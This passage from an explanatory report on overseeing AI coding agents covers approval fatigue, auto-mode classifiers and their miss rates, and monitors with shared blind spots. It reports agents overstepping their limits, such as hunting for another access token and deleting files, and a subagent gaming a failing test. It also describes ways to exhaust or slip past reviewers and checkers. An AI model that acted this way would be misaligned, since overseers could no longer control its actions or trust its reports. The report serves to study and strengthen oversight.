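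The person at the keyboard can see more than the orchestrator. They can open a running subagent's record, read its steps and write to it directly. Permission requests also appear in the main session with the subagent's name. But while the person follows one of 20 subagents, they aren't watching the other 19. Claude Code's display doesn't make it easy to go back, because a subagent that finishes successfully disappears from the panel at once and one that fails stays for only 30 seconds. A subagent that does the wrong thing without an error counts as successful, so it also disappears at once.

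Even when a subagent reads a user's message before its current command finishes, the message may not stop the harm, because the command moves to the background and keeps running. In the case of the 48,000 deleted files, such a message could have changed what the agent did next without stopping the script that was deleting them.

Asynchronous reports can also become outdated. Suppose the billing subagent tests its work at 10:00 and sends its report at 10:05, but another subagent changes the shared date component at 10:03. The report accurately describes an earlier version of the program, and an orchestrator that relies on it may build on a test result that is now wrong. To avoid this, the orchestrator would have to know which version each subagent tested and what has changed since. When Anthropic considered asynchronous delegation in 2025, it listed consistency between subagents and the spread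 of errors among the difficulties it expected.

Practitioners therefore tend to recommend small teams. Schmid thinks the strongest models can manage two to four long-lived subagents reasonably well. Garg prefers two to four in one wave, and Osmani recommends three to five. These rules of thumb come from experience, not experiments. Garg worked his out for one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and newer models may manage more.

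Garg also advises dividing the work by the knowledge it requires. Two of his four subagents worked on different files in the same part of the program, so both had to learn the same design and testing conventions before they could start. Giving both tasks to one subagent would have avoided the repetition and left the orchestrator with one fewer report to reconcile.

### Swarms of hundreds and thousands

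Some current systems far exceed these recommendations. *Kimi K2.6*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of a model it released in April 2026, describes a swarm of up to 300 subagents that carry out 4,000 coordinated steps. The previous version allowed 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. At full size, each subagent takes about 13 steps on average, so most tasks are short, such as finding the leading video creators in one of 100 subject areas.

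The orchestrator can direct so many subagents because it reads very little from each. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* explains that subagents keep the details in their own contexts and report only key conclusions. The model's context held 262,144 tokens in the company's tests. If the orchestrator kept all 300 reports in a context that size, they could average at most about 870 tokens each, even with no room left for the task itself.

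Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator for this work and left the subagents unchanged. It rewarded the orchestrator for the quality of the final result, for real parallel work, and for the share of subtasks completed. Only the reward for quality encourages catching a subagent's mistake, and only when the mistake affects the result. The reward for completed subtasks might even discourage this, since accepting a doubtful report adds to the number completed.

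Moonshot AI also describes a version in which the coordinator detects when an agent fails or stalls and gives its task to another. This is useful. Without reading an agent's work, though, the coordinator can easily tell that the agent has stalled but not whether an answer it returned on time is right.

The company's evidence on quality is mixed. In the announcement, the model scored 83.2 alone and 86.3 with a swarm on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The help page lists 15.9 and 33.3 percent for the same test, which must come from a very different setup. The announcement describes its test settings in more detail, so its smaller gain is probably the better guide to this model.

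The largest swarms have worked on mathematics. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how 1,000 of Anthropic's agents used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The original version, published in September, had needed only dozens of agents. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a mathematics problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) identifies the problem as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also reports a dispute over credit, in which researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used leaked details of other work.

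If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, together they did about 100 years of work. No person or orchestrator could have followed more than a tiny part of it. But hard problems do not always need so many agents. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each of the 372 results OpenAI released in October took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, far too little for a swarm of that size.

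Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of supervision. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so it doesn't matter how many failed attempts the agents made or what they left out of their reports. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this takes much less reading than checking the proof. Software shares part of this advantage because tests can reveal many errors quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast software with law, where a qualified person has to assess the work. An orchestrator that receives 300 legal summaries has no equivalent of a proof checker, so it depends much more on each subagent reporting its work accurately.

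Anthropic's research test and Moonshot AI's benchmarks measured the quality of final answers. An orchestrator can score well on these even after accepting wrong reports, because some errors may not affect the answer and other subagents may make up for the rest. A developer could also use the planted-error test for human reviewers here, by altering some of the reports and counting how many of the altered ones the orchestrator questions. Some alterations should contradict another report, while others should hide a problem that can be found only in the files or the full record. If the orchestrator catches the contradictions but misses the hidden problems, better summaries alone won't help much, and it will have to inspect more of the work itself.

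## Does asking a person to approve each action work?

Asking a person to approve each action stops few of the dangerous ones when nearly all requests are routine. Review can't come too late, because the agent waits until someone agrees. But the person still has to read each request and recognise a bad one, and most people soon stop reading closely. They do better when the prompt explains the action's consequences, although each decision then takes longer.

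### One dangerous command per session

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also tested its classifier, an automatic checker that can block an action before it happens, on the same commands.

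The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The two results overlap as follows.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

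The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving many requests.

Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, though, because five in six testers failed to stop even the early commands. A break every few minutes would not have prevented those early failures. The testers may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts at work, or they may not have understood the command.

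The experiment has several limits. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be with their employer's database. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that the classifier would become the default on most of its plans. Its account of the experiment doesn't say how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. (Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms separately.)

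In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. He notes that the classifier missed 11 percent of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads.

Anthropic also studied sessions from real work in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work, and because the figures don't show how often harm occurred in unflagged sessions.

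### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Two smaller studies from 2026 found people much better at refusing bad requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 people had to approve every action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each volunteer 12 requests. The table includes only the 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action.

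| Study | Bad requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |

The most likely explanation is how often the bad requests came. Someone who has just refused a request has much more reason to read the next one than someone who has seen 50 harmless requests in a row. Ordinary work with an agent is closer to Anthropic's experiment in this respect, so the experiment's lower figure is probably the better estimate of what a reviewer of 20 subagents would catch.

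The studies also differ in what they count as a bad request. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task, and some were mild. One was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. Excluding that call, the group refused about 68 percent of the bad requests.

### What the prompt shows

In most of the unsafe requests that Hossain and colleagues wrote, the action looks harmless by itself. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the earlier steps show that the file contains data the user said not to send.

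Four groups of 20 people reviewed such requests with different prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

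More information clearly helped. Organising the same facts better seemed to help further, but the study was too small to rule out that it made no difference. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The better prompts also took about twice as long to review, at 33 seconds each. At that rate, reviewing the software team's estimated 4.8 irreversible actions a minute would take nearly three people working without a break.

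Information may also explain why Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. The approval rate alone doesn't show how well users review commands, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if that many were fine. The rate for plans is more informative because it shows that users are willing to say no. Plans describe a whole approach, come up less often than commands, and take little effort to change because the work has not begun. But people also reject plans for other reasons, including taste, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how much danger they catch.

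A permission prompt usually gives reviewers far less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes are the most informative, but most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even an expert may be unable to judge such a line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The command is routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so at least six involved both.

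### Fatigue, trust or better supervision?

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Many users had also written rules that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which is almost the same as allowing everything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, its coding agent, did this too.

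These users may be tired of prompts, have good reason to trust the agent, or have found a better way to supervise it. The main evidence for the last explanation is Anthropic's February 2026 finding that both automatic approval and interruptions become more common with experience.

Anthropic lists other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code also asked new users to approve each action by default, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste. The rise in interruptions is also small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarized the same data by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users interrupt 9 percent of turns, which is only about one interruption in 110 actions if a turn contains about ten actions,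 as in Anthropic's later data.

There is some evidence that users' trust in agents is justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. But success on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how often an agent will delete the wrong thing, and a user can go months without seeing that happen.

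Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found all three explanations at once:

- A third (33.6 percent) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6 percent approved them by default.
- Three-quarters (76.6 percent) checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others.
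- While the agent worked, 69.2 percent would interrupt or redirect it, but 40.2 percent said they let it run with little active monitoring.

These figures are self-reported, and few people like to admit carelessness, so the true rates of inattention are probably higher. One interviewee was under such time pressure that they tested the result and shipped it without reading anything.

Saving attention for risky requests makes sense if the reviewer can tell which requests are risky. The developer who lost 48,000 files would have seen a request to run a script, which doesn't look like a deletion.

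The evidence for fatigue is the strongest of the three, because Anthropic's testers became worse within a single session. Growing trust could also have caused this, but that trust would have been unjustified, since the command was clearly dangerous whenever it appeared. The case for better supervision is still open, because none of these studies showed a dangerous action to people who were monitoring an agent instead of approving its steps. Nobody knows whether they would have stopped it in time, though they almost certainly would not have stopped a deletion that takes nine seconds.

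In the February study, Anthropic advised regulators not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so this advice serves its interests, but the evidence on prompts supports it. The company still tells customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it acknowledged in an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier is "arguably a regression". The advice to regulators and the advice to customers are compatible if people are asked for approval rarely enough to remain careful.

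### How much should reach the reviewer?

Emre Turan's model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) shows how asking more often can make a system less safe. A guard gives each action a risk score. It allows the action if the score is low and otherwise escalates it, which means sending it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

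$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the number the reviewer can do before getting tired. If $C$ is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. At 12 reviews a minute, this reviewer would reach that lowest rate in under six minutes.

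A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard escalates too little and allows it, or if the guard escalates so much that harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous one arrives. Turan applied the model to 125 actions that he had labelled by hand and found that the safest share to escalate was below 100 percent.

| Reviewer capacity | Share escalated | Dangerous actions that get through |
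|---|---|---|
| 25 reviews | 64% (the safest share) | 42% |
| 25 reviews | 100% | 57% |

An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. If someone hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and the guard escalates 88 percent of routine actions, the malicious one gets past the reviewer 40 percent of the time. If the guard escalates only 26 percent, the reviewer is still fresh and catches it. A busy team of subagents could tire its reviewer in the same way without anyone intending it.

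This is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, as Turan states, and he assigned the labels himself. The model also has no recovery, so taking a break doesn't reduce a reviewer's fatigue.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous actions even early in a session. Multiplying every reliability in the model by 0.17 leaves the safest share of actions to escalate at 64 percent, but reducing the number of prompts then helps little. About 90 percent of dangerous actions get through at that share, compared with 93 percent when the guard escalates everything.

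*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes that reducing the number of approval prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. The paper simulated several approval policies and found that their ranking changed with the assumptions about fatigue.

In Yan's experiment, reducing the number of prompts didn't help. Another group of 35 people first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 67 percent of the bad requests that reached them, compared with 40 percent in the group that approved every action. Overall they blocked only about 40 percent of the bad actions. The reason is unclear, but having written rules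 may have made people feel protected. A session with 18 actions is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the result doesn't contradict Turan's model, but it shows that people can approve carelessly without being worn out.

### Does the work wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they consider a more fundamental problem than tired reviewers. The person who is supposed to check an agent's plans, commands and explanations is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. Approving becomes routine, and people make routine decisions quickly and without much thought.

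Over time, supervisors may also lose the skill they need, which rest doesn't restore. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in the hardest cases. A reviewer who no longer writes code may gradually get worse at spotting bad code.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce agents whose output sounds more confident and is easier to skim, even if no developer intends this. The risk is plausible, but the paper does not show that this has happened.

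The paper groups its remedies into six kinds:

- Friction at important moments, for example by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Fewer and better decisions, such as reviewing a finished unit of work as a whole, with software checking whatever does not require judgement.
- Monitoring of the reviewers, including whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and whether they catch planted errors.
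- Training in how to evaluate an agent's work, and regular practice at doing the work without AI.
- Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Roles in which the reviewer is competent, has no stake in approval, and is rewarded for careful review instead of volume.

These remedies have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge performance. Users may also dislike the friction. Early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that do less to prevent over-reliance.

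Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents differ from search engines, so people may not adapt to them in the same way. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and asks the user to permit them. They also argue that better tools are only part of the solution, because a clearer display doesn't help someone who is exhausted or whose bonus depends on output. The results from Hossain and colleagues fit this view fairly well, since the best prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half but still left a quarter.

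Mitchell and colleagues did not test the remedies, and much of their evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The experiments with prompts suggest which remedies to try first. Breaks address the decline from 17 to 5 percent, but asking reviewers for fewer and better decisions also addresses the much larger number of commands that they miss when fresh. A software team could have its reviewer approve plans, finished pieces of work, and the few irreversible actions that software can identify. The reviewer should probably not be the developer waiting for the result, because that developer loses time with every refusal.

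## Can a fast automatic checker stand in for the slow supervisor?

A fast automatic checker can take over most routine approvals. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than professional testers did, and it isn't subject to fatigue. But it still misses some dangerous actions, and these may be the same ones the agent failed to recognise as dangerous. For irreversible actions, a checker works better alongside fixed rules and human review than in place of them.

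### How auto mode decides

The best-documented checker for coding agents is auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Anthropic described the order of decisions in March 2026:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. It suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
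2. It also allows the agent to edit files inside the project, because people can review those edits later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the start of a subagent. A quick filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

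The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removed the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page. The agent still reads those results, so a separate program scans them and warns the agent about suspicious content.

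This protection leaves the classifier with less context. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. In the case of the 48,000 deleted files, such a checker could have read the deletion script but probably would not have discovered that the test folder contained links to the live project. Anthropic has since filled one such gap by having Claude Code check for unsaved changes to a project before a command that could discard them, and show the classifier what it found.

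Auto mode is better suited to the PocketOS case. That agent ran in Cursor, without auto mode, but it searched through files for another access token after an error, which is one of the behaviours Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier to block.

### When work passes to a subagent

Delegation makes it harder to tell what the user has authorised. Suppose the reviewer asks the orchestrator to tidy up old branches (separate lines of work on the same program), and the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete every branch on the shared server that nobody has changed for three months. In the subagent's session, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the deletion looks like exactly what the user asked for, even if they meant only the branches on their own computer.

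To catch this, the classifier checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the instruction with the reviewer's own words, and it can block the delegation. According to Anthropic's documentation, version 2.1.178 added this check. Earlier versions checked the subagent's actions and finished work, but not the task it received.

While the subagent works, its actions go through the same checks as the orchestrator's, and the subagent's own permission settings can't loosen them. When it finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because a subagent whose task was harmless when approved may have read planted instructions halfway through. If the review finds a problem, the orchestrator receives the results with a security warning at the top. The actions have already happened by then, so the warning can only stop the orchestrator from relying on the results.

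The final review covers much of what an orchestrator never sees, but it checks for danger, not poor work. The billing subagent that rewrote a failing test would probably pass, because its edit was inside the project and the default rule against weakening tests covers only tests that protect security.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier in March 2026 on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

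| | Quick filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the filter has flagged. It can clear a false alarm, but it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter has allowed, so adding it can only raise the number of misses. It reduced the false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also approved roughly five of the 52 overreaching actions that the filter would have stopped.

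This exchange can be worthwhile for the software team. Suppose all of its 36,000 actions an hour go to the classifier and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The filter alone would block about 3,060 harmless actions an hour and miss a dangerous one roughly every four hours. With the reasoning stage, the classifier would block only 144 harmless actions an hour but miss a dangerous one about every 100 minutes. A team that can undo most mistakes might prefer to include the reasoning stage. If one mistake could destroy the company's data, the extra interruptions from using the filter alone would be worth accepting.

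In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

The 17 percent is a rough estimate because it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this sample to tune the quick filter, which could make the filter's 6.6 percent look better than it would on new cases.

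Later tests gave very different miss rates. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, the classifier missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. The company also reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improved classifier also caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed in a set Anthropic had never seen.

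*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result, using tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, partly because more than a third of actions that changed something never reached the classifier. The classifier also missed 70 percent of the dangerous actions it did judge and blocked 32 percent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from ordinary work, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's. The results suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has set the limits.

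### When the human comes back in

A refusal normally goes back to the agent, which has to find a safer way to do the task. In the example above, about 98 percent of refusals would be false alarms even with the reasoning stage. That is far too many for a person to keep reviewing carefully, but each one usually wastes only one of the agent's attempts.

As a circuit breaker, auto mode returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total, so the total catches problems spread over a long session.

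If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.4 percent would produce three in a row about once in 15 million sets of three actions. But they probably cluster, because an agent may try several versions of the same harmless step. Three refusals in a row still suggest a problem, either that the agent is overreaching or that the classifier lacks information. The total number of refusals is less informative in a long session, since false alarms alone would reach 20 after about 5,000 actions.

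Unattended runs usually have nobody to hand control back to. In March, Anthropic's design ended such a run once it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the refused action does not run but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending an overnight run, but it also lets an agent keep attempting forbidden actions until morning without anyone stepping in.

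### Fixed rules instead of a model

Besanson argues in *SARC* that a checker should not normally call a language model while the agent is working. He calls such a check "structurally suspect" because it can double the time per step and is unpredictable in the same way as the agent it checks. A fixed rule that checks the amount on a purchase order takes a few microseconds to a few milliseconds and always gives the same answer for the same order. If a check requires understanding language, he recommends turning that judgement into a rule or a deterministic classifier in advance.

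SARC applies rules before, during and after an action, and has a separate process for referring decisions to a person. The strictest rules belong in the tool itself or outside the agent's process, where the agent can't avoid them. An instruction in the agent's prompt is the weakest way to enforce a rule. For subagents, SARC allows an action only if everyone in the chain of delegation has the authority to take it, so an orchestrator that may not delete shared branches can't authorize a subagent to delete them. If the orchestrator does have that authority, the rule provides no way to determine whether the reviewer wanted the branches deleted.

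In 50 runs of a simulated purchasing task, SARC allowed no violations of its strictest rules. This is weak evidence about real use, because the simulation gave SARC rules that identified every violation exactly. When Besanson added errors to the rules and failures in their enforcement, more violations got through as those errors and failures increased. A checker will also consistently miss any kind of harm that its rules don't cover.

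Delay is a fairly weak objection to auto mode, because file reads and edits within the project skip the classifier and the quick filter outputs only one word. Unpredictability is a stronger objection, and Anthropic partly accepts it. If a user says "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes, the classifier treats this as a reason to block the upload. But the instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

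Fixed rules work best for limits that someone can state exactly, such as Citigroup's limit on the value of an order. They can't be used to determine whether "clean up the PR" includes permission to overwrite shared history. The classifier can attempt that judgement, but it makes most of its mistakes there.

### A cheap filter that calls a model

SupervisorAgent, from *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, uses fixed rules to decide when a language model should review an agent's work. The rules trigger a review when they detect an explicit error, repetitive or inefficient behaviour, or a very long tool result. The model then receives the task and the agent's recent steps. It can let the agent continue, give it a hint, correct or shorten the result, or start another agent to verify the result.

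On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, a team of agents solved 50.9 percent of the tasks both with and without SupervisorAgent, but used 30 percent fewer tokens with it, even counting the supervisor's own. The supervisor accounted for about 15 percent of all tokens and added less than 90 seconds per task. This is good evidence that a supervisor can save work by looking only when something seems wrong.

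SupervisorAgent does not show that its filter would prevent harm, because the filter could miss a dangerous command that succeeds at the first attempt and returns a short message. At PocketOS, the filter would probably have reacted to the credential error that came before the deletion. But SupervisorAgent would then have tried to help the agent solve the error, without necessarily checking what the agent had permission to do. A safety version would need filters for signs of danger, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders.

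### A simple controller that takes over

Aircraft and robot engineers have long dealt with controllers that are too complex to prove safe. In the Simplex design, a complex controller does the normal work while a monitor tracks the machine's state. When the machine nears the boundary of safe operation, the monitor hands control to a much simpler backup controller that engineers have already proved safe.

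In May 2016, an automatic system that works on the same principle saved an F-16 student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and ordered the student three times to recover, but could not take the controls. At about the time of the third call, the automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up.

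The monitor must act before the machine breaks a rule, because by then it may be too late to recover. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. If a car is at distance $d$ from the wall, travels at speed $v$ and can slow down by at most $a$, its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$. It is safe only while

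$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

A car that has 25 metres left to stop and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can safely travel at up to 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, a car moving at $v$ metres per second covers another $0.5v$ metres before it starts to slow, and the limit falls to about 59 kilometres an hour. A slower monitor therefore has to intervene earlier.

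The main advantage of Simplex is that engineers don't have to prove the complex controller safe. They can replace it without repeating the proof for the backup. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that safety still depends on the monitor and the backup running correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

Proving in advance that the backup is safe can also be hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one case study, the design provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks steering them occasionally gave unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the safety layer for machines with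 learned components.

Simplex is harder to apply to a coding agent. Refusing an action and waiting is often a reasonable backup, like stopping a car, but there is no formula for how close a shell command is to causing a disaster such as deleting a database. The design works better for quantities that software can measure and predict, such as Knight Capital's position in unwanted shares.

### Shared blind spots

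A checker is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Two checkers that each miss 17 percent of dangerous actions will both miss the same action about 3 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 17 percent of the time if their errors overlap completely.

There is good reason to expect the checker and the agent to share some mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a team of investment agents, warns that agents built on the same model can turn 21 apparently different methods into "a single hidden bet". Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, so it comes from the same company as the agent and is sometimes the same model.

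Anthropic's test on real overreaching actions already includes some of the effect of shared blind spots, because a Claude model was judging mistakes made by Claude agents. The classifier missed 17 percent of these actions but only 5.7 percent of the artificial data leaks. Shared blind spots could explain part of the difference, but the real actions may also have been harder to judge because each was an attempt to do the user's task.

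One response is to give the checker information that differs from the agent's. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that future agents will probably need several layers of monitoring that fail in different ways. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that several models reading the same document amount to one monitor. Auto mode's classifier sees different material from the agent, and Anthropic found that it performed worse on overreaching actions when it also received the agent's explanations and tool results. That supports hiding the explanations, although Anthropic thinks the shorter record may also have been easier to read.

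Using a model from another company should help too, but there is less evidence for it. *The Self Driving Portfolio* recommends mixing model families and suggests a way to test this, but doesn't report a result. If capable models increasingly make the same errors, a model from another company may be less independent than it seems. The paper also recommends combining language models with deterministic programs, which don't share a model's misunderstandings. Fixed rules have blind spots too, but these come from whoever wrote the rules.

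A human reviewer's errors partly overlap with the checker's. Anthropic's testers refused 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, apparently because the missed commands were harder for people too.

### Depending on a checker that nobody watches

A good checker spares the supervisor from reading 600 actions a minute, but the supervisor then depends on a classifier that makes decisions just as fast. If the classifier stops working properly, the supervisor may not notice.

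A checker's complete failures are fairly easy to handle. When auto mode's classifier returns no decision, Claude Code denies the action, so a broken classifier stops work instead of approving everything. If the final review of a subagent fails this way, the orchestrator still gets the results, but with a warning that they are unreviewed.

Wrong approvals are harder to notice than wrong refusals, which appear in a list the user can inspect. A dangerous action that the checker misses looks like any other approved action. If the checker misses one every 100 minutes, a reviewer who samples 12 actions a minute would find one only about every 80 working hours. Planting known dangerous actions would reveal a decline in the checker's accuracy much sooner.

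## Which limits should be set before the agents start?

The most important limits cap what the agents can reach and how much harm they can do together before someone stops them. A rate limit on actions is enough when every action could do about the same amount of harm. When the harm varies widely, it is better to score each action by the harm it could do and limit the total score. The supervisor also needs to limit how long agents run, how many there are and how far they can delegate, because otherwise an agent can get around its limits by starting more agents.

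### The token bucket

The usual algorithm for a rate limit is the token bucket, which comes from computer networking. The bucket holds up to $b$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens a second until it is full. Each action uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the software refuses the action or makes it wait. (These tokens have nothing to do with the units of text that language models process.) An agent that starts with a full bucket can take at most

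$$b + rt$$

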